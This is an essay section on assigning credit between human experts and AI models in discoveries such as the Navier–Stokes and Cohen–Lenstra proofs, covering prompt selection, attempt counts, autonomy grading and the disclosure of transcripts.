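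Counting bits gives a similar result. At Gwern's upper estimate of half a bit per character, a 100-word prompt of about 600 characters could contain 300 bits. Even if nine tenths of those bits made no difference to the result, the remaining 30 would equal the information in choosing one output from about a billion. A long prompt can therefore determine far more of the result than selection does, provided the model can follow it. DALL-E 2 apparently could not follow prompts written for DALL-E 3.

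A prompt can also contain part of the answer. A biologist who asks whether contamination could explain a failed experiment has already suggested a diagnosis, unlike a beginner who types "it didn't work". Likewise, each of GPT-2's poems continued from two opening lines by a professional poet.

Choosing the best output can't always make up for a poor prompt. If a bad prompt cuts the success rate from 2% to 0.001%, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is only 0.1%. If someone tries 20 prompts and reports only the best score, they have selected among prompts as well as outputs.

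Small edits can matter as much as long prompts. A person who changes one word in a 10,000-word story, choosing from a vocabulary of 20,000 words, picks one of 200 million possible edits, which supplies up to 28 bits of information. Correcting an obvious spelling mistake adds almost none, because anyone would have made the same change. A one-word edit that reverses the ending may be the most important decision in the story, even though a count of changed words would treat it the same as the spelling correction.

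The most direct way to measure these contributions is to remove them one at a time. The table gives invented success rates for a task that an expert does with a model.

| | Random output | Chosen by the expert | Chosen and edited by the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 20% | 35% | 60% |
| Expert's prompt | 50% | 60% | 70% |

The expert's prompt adds 30 points to a random output, while selection adds 15 points with the plain prompt and 10 with the expert's. The whole process adds 50 points, but the credit for each step depends on the order in which the steps are counted, as it did with expertise and the model. Researchers could ask novices to choose from the same outputs. If the novices' choices succeeded as often as the expert's, selection on this task would need little expertise, and a program might be able to do it.

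Most of this takes little effort if people keep the outputs they discard. Anyone could later pick one at random and have judges compare it with the published version without knowing which is which.

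## How should credit be assigned when a person and a model make a discovery together?

A proof that passes a computer check is correct, whoever found it. The check doesn't show who or what was needed to find it, because people can contribute at many points besides picking the best output. They can:

- choose the problem
- supply ideas, in person or through published work
- steer the model as it works, for instance by moving it to a more promising approach
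- check that the answer addresses the question they meant to ask
- discard failures
- decide what to announce

The Shapley value could turn such a list into percentages, but other rules would give different ones. An account of who did each step is more useful. The cases below differ mainly in how much of that account is public.

### Ten thousand agents and a few decisions

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In September 2026 an OpenAI system proved that when a smooth outside force acts on a fluid starting at rest, the fluid's speed can grow without limit in a finite time. The proof settled one of the $1 million Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the work was divided.

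| Step | OpenAI's staff | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Tried all the open Millennium problems after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two | – |
| Finding ideas | Asked groups of agents to explore different approaches | Found the proof, building on published work |
| Steering | Moved agents from other problems to this one and had the groups' insights pooled | Summarised each group's most useful insights |
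| Checking | – | Wrote a version for the proof checker Lean in 17 hours |

The turning point came on an easier problem, the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on them and surprised the staff by solving a version with no outside force. The staff then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target and gave the agents working on it the Euler solution. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started.

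Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI described this as "very little human input". He also said that his team had no research-level expertise in fluid dynamics and couldn't meaningfully contribute to the mathematics, according to TNW's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, so the staff probably didn't supply the key ideas. But moving agents between problems and pooling their findings requires little knowledge of fluid dynamics, and we don't know whether the agents would have succeeded without those decisions. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages on the problem, so counting messages would make the human share look tiny, as counting requests did for the espionage campaign.

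Much of the human contribution came from people outside OpenAI. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the strategy to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who combined an infinite sequence of well-behaved solutions into one that blows up. Their method needed a force too irregular to meet the prize's conditions, and the AI system found a way to make it smooth.

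Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa therefore deserve a large share of the credit for the discovery. Their contribution does little to weaken the evidence of the model's capability, because anyone who uses the model can give it the same published papers. Help from an operator can weaken that evidence more, because the next user may not be able to provide it.

### The credit dispute

The rumour turned out to concern Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. About 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement, they published their own AI-assisted result, a blowup of the Euler equations under a smooth force.

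Buckmaster says the pair put their drafts into OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, throughout the project. He asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on those sessions and says he got no answer. He says he doesn't know whether it used their data and isn't accusing anyone. He also says that the claim of very little human input turned out to be untrue, and that Bubeck twice said he wanted Alpöge removed from authorship.

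Bubeck denies ever asking to remove Alpöge from the authorship of his own work. He says they were discussing a rewrite of OpenAI's proof with Buckmaster as lead author, and that he thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of OpenAI's work. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. It first said it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. A day later, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, it said that Buckmaster's prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system in any way, including through training.

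OpenAI recognises the pair's priority on the forced Euler problem and says that the two teams' proofs differ significantly. Different proofs are good evidence against copying a finished argument but weaker evidence against borrowing a hint. Logs could show what the agents had read and when the main idea first appeared, but not what the model had learned in training.

The rumour helped OpenAI, even by the company's own account. It contained no mathematics, but a report that someone has solved a famous problem is a good reason to spend money working on that problem. Bubeck put the computing cost at several million dollars.

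The comparison between the two teams doesn't show that expertise had stopped mattering. People with no expertise in the subject got further than a mathematician who had worked on it for a year, but the teams also had different models and very different amounts of computing power.

Authorship is a separate problem because in mathematics it carries responsibility as well as credit. *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, the paper containing the proof, lists OpenAI as its only author. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), an independent body at the Institute for Advanced Study, restates the usual norm that authors should understand their argument, check it themselves and take full responsibility for it. AGMAI points out that people can now prompt a model to produce arguments they cannot understand.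 A person in that position could fairly claim credit for choosing the problem but could not explain the proof, as an author should be able to do.

### One mathematician with DeepMind's agents

In early December 2026, Google DeepMind and the mathematician Carlo Pagano posted a proof of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture for the prime 5. The conjecture, made in 1984, predicts statistics about how badly unique factorisation fails in number systems where a number can factor into primes in more than one way. Mathematicians had proved the simplest case, for the prime 3, in 1971.

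Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture*, reports that DeepMind's multi-agent system Cogentic generated the arguments. 新智元 (2026), in the Chinese news report *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证*, names Pagano as the only human collaborator and says Cogentic also wrote the Lean version.

"Only human collaborator" could describe someone who typed in the conjecture and waited, or someone who told the agents at three crucial moments which approach to abandon. Because both could lead to exactly the same proof, the Lean code would not show which happened, though Pagano's messages to the agents would. DeepMind had not yet released the code, according to Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026).

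Pagano was also unusually well prepared. He is a visiting researcher at DeepMind and contributed to *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the company's mathematics agent Aletheia. A later version, Aletheia2, was part of the new work. He therefore had domain expertise and probably considerable skill in working with these systems. The proof is excellent evidence of what such a person can achieve with DeepMind's agents, but weaker evidence of what another mathematician could.

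### When people only carry out the plan

OpenAI restricted the human role much more tightly in a laboratory test with the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio, described in *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025). GPT-5 proposed changes to a cloning procedure, which joins pieces of DNA and puts them into bacteria to be copied. Scientists carried out the proposals and gave the model the best results from each round. The prompts were standardised, with no human input beyond clarifying questions.

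The final procedure produced 79 times as many verified clones as the original from the same amount of DNA. GPT-5 had proposed 44 versions of the joining step over five rounds and 13 versions of the step that gets DNA into the bacteria. The scientists first measured each version only once, so some of the top results were probably lucky. When they retested the top eight joining reactions, many of the gains shrank. The 79-fold figure comes from later experiments with three repeats, so it is not just the luckiest of 57 single measurements.

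Most of the improvement came from concentrating the bacteria before adding the DNA, a simple change that gave a 36-fold gain. A new combination of two proteins, which OpenAI presents as the most notable discovery, gave a 2.6-fold gain.

Because the prompts were fixed, it is easier to credit the model with these proposals than with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes strategy. But people still helped by how they set up the problem. They chose a procedure whose results could be counted within a day or two, dropped the usual requirement to do the joining step at a single temperature, and ruled out one class of ingredients.

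The researchers also had a robot carry out one of the early improved versions of the procedure, which partly tested whether the result depended on the scientists' manual skill. Few claims of AI discovery include such a check. The improved version gave a 2.1-fold gain over the standard procedure for the robot and a 2.4-fold gain for people. The robot got only about a tenth as many bacterial colonies as people did with either procedure, so manual skill still greatly affected the absolute result, but the model's relative improvement held when the robot did the work.

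The study had no control arm in which scientists proposed 57 changes of their own. It shows that GPT-5 could improve the procedure when people carried out its plans, but not that GPT-5 did better than those people would have done alone.

### The missing denominator

A list of successes gives no success rate without the number of attempts. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented "a selection of ten results" on problems with no progress on the main question for at least a decade. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI put the cost at under $2,000 per solution but didn't say how many problems it had spent that much on without solving. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems* compared this to a lottery winner who mentions only the price of the winning ticket.

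If a model produced ten correct proofs and each attempt at a problem cost $2,000, the cost per proof, including failed attempts, would be $4,000 if the model tried 20 problems and $200,000 if it tried 1,000.

In October 2026, OpenAI released a much larger set of results and disclosed how many problems it had tried. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the resulting papers into 372 groups. If each group corresponds to one problem, the model succeeded on about 9% of them, which is a remarkable rate for open research problems. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. People therefore had much less room to steer the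 model than in the Navier–Stokes effort.

The 9% applies to the problems OpenAI gave the model. A mathematician can't assume it also applies to her own problem, because OpenAI may have chosen problems that suited the model.

The First Proof challenge avoided this by having outside mathematicians choose the problems. Ten of them each posted a question whose proof they had written but not published, and gave AI researchers a week to solve it. In *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches*, Armstrong, Kempe and Munos report solving two of the ten with AI. With only ten problems, the 95% confidence interval for this success rate runs from about 3% to 56%. They also concluded that a single prompt isn't enough, so the result reflects the three researchers' work as well as the models'.

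*Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten First Proof problems, and that staff sometimes suggested it retry strategies that had looked fruitful in earlier attempts. Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* points out that the rules forbade such input. A suggestion like this may contain no new mathematics, but it gives the model a person's judgement about which failed attempts were close to working.

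Human referees graded several AI systems' answers to a second batch of ten problems, using a scale from flawless to rejected, according to Harvard FAS. Lauren Williams, one of the mathematicians involved, told Scientific American that this was much closer to a proper benchmark.

### Seven hundred Erdős problems

The numerator of a success rate needs a definition too. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open questions, which Thomas Bloom has collected in an online database. Feng and colleagues describe running the AI system Aletheia on 700 listed as open. The system checked its own answers and kept 212 that might be right, and human experts were able to grade 200 of them.

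| What counts as success | Number | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Technically correct answer | 63 | 31.5% of graded answers |
| Correct answer to the question Erdős meant | 13 | 6.5% of graded answers |
| Open question that the system solved autonomously | 4 | 0.6% of all 700 problems |

Someone could honestly quote any of these rates, although the highest is about 55 times the lowest. Fifty of the technically correct answers relied on a reading of the question that Erdős would not have intended, and some of the other 13 repeated solutions already in the literature. Experts had to separate these from the real discoveries.

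Lean wouldn't have removed that work. Quanta Magazine notes that people must still check that the statement Lean verified is the one mathematicians set out to prove. They can compare the statement with an official wording for a famous problem such as Navier–Stokes, but they may need a specialist to explain what an obscure question from the 1960s meant.

The sweep used a model from around the start of 2026, so its rates are weak evidence of current models' rates. Comparing them with OpenAI's 9% doesn't measure how much models improved in between, because the problems were different.

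### Grading autonomy

Feng and colleagues also propose a scale for AI-assisted mathematics. It grades a result's significance from negligible novelty to landmark breakthrough and separately classifies the work as primarily human, a collaboration, or essentially autonomous.

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is clearly a landmark, but its autonomy is harder to grade. If the scale measures where the mathematical ideas came from, Bubeck's account supports "essentially autonomous". The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) instead describes the proof as the output of mathematicians and AI models working together, which would make it a collaboration. "Collaboration" seems the safer label, since the staff redirected the agents and the winning group received pooled insights from other groups. The Euler result fits "essentially autonomous" better, because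 the staff seem to have done little beyond choosing the problem and starting the agents.

A single grade can't show whether a person supplied a lemma or decided when to add 5,000 agents, and it leaves out the number of failures. Feng and colleagues suggest publishing "human-AI interaction cards" that record the important prompts and outputs, which would let readers judge the human role for themselves.

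### The model alone, or this expert with the model?

Announcements of AI discoveries often fail to distinguish between two claims that need different evidence. One is that the model can make such a discovery alone, and the other is that a particular expert can make it with the model.

| Evidence | The model can do this alone | This expert can do it with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and full transcripts | People gave only the problem and fixed instructions | The expert's ideas and decisions are on record |
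| Attempt counts | All problems and runs with the same setup | All problems the expert tried with the model |
| Comparison | Other operators, or a simple script, do about as well | The expert does worse without the model |

If the first claim is true, anyone with access to the model and enough computing power can get a similar result, which matters a great deal when the discovery is dangerous. If only the second is true, the number of capable experts is still a limit.

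Transcripts are necessary, but they can't show whether the model would have found an expert's idea without help. A rerun by a different operator can test this. For example, OpenAI could give its model the Euler problem again and let a fixed program decide when to pool the agents' results. This should cost far less than repeating the Navier–Stokes effort. The agents would need a copy of the internet from before September 2026, because otherwise they could look up the published proof.

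Outsiders can't run this test, because OpenAI's model is internal. The European Mathematical Society calls the lack of access a major problem, and AGMAI asks companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that other researchers can't use. Companies could take a smaller step that would also help with credit, by publishing their prompts and attempt counts and letting a few outside mathematicians run the same model on problems they choose. OpenAI did offer to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all the prompts it had used for Navier–Stokes.

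### Human scientists select too

Scientists also choose problems they expect to solve, and they rarely publish their failures. Mathematicians are awarded prizes without anyone counting the theorems they failed to prove, so it may seem unfair to count a model's failures.

This reply is right about credit. A correct proof is just as valuable if it followed a thousand failures, and OpenAI's ten results would deserve the same admiration however many attempts there turned out to have been.

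It works less well for claims about capability, which are predictions about the next problem. Selective reporting also misleads people about human research, and scientists in some fields now register their studies in advance to prevent it. The problem can be much larger with a model. A mathematician may spend years on one hard question, so her time limits how many failures she can have, and colleagues often know about them. A company can give a model 4,000 questions in weeks, and outsiders will know only what the company tells them.

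A mathematician who picks a promising problem is using her own judgement, and she will bring it to the next problem. When a company's staff pick the problem, they supply that judgement, and another user of the model would have to supply their own unless the model can choose good problems too.
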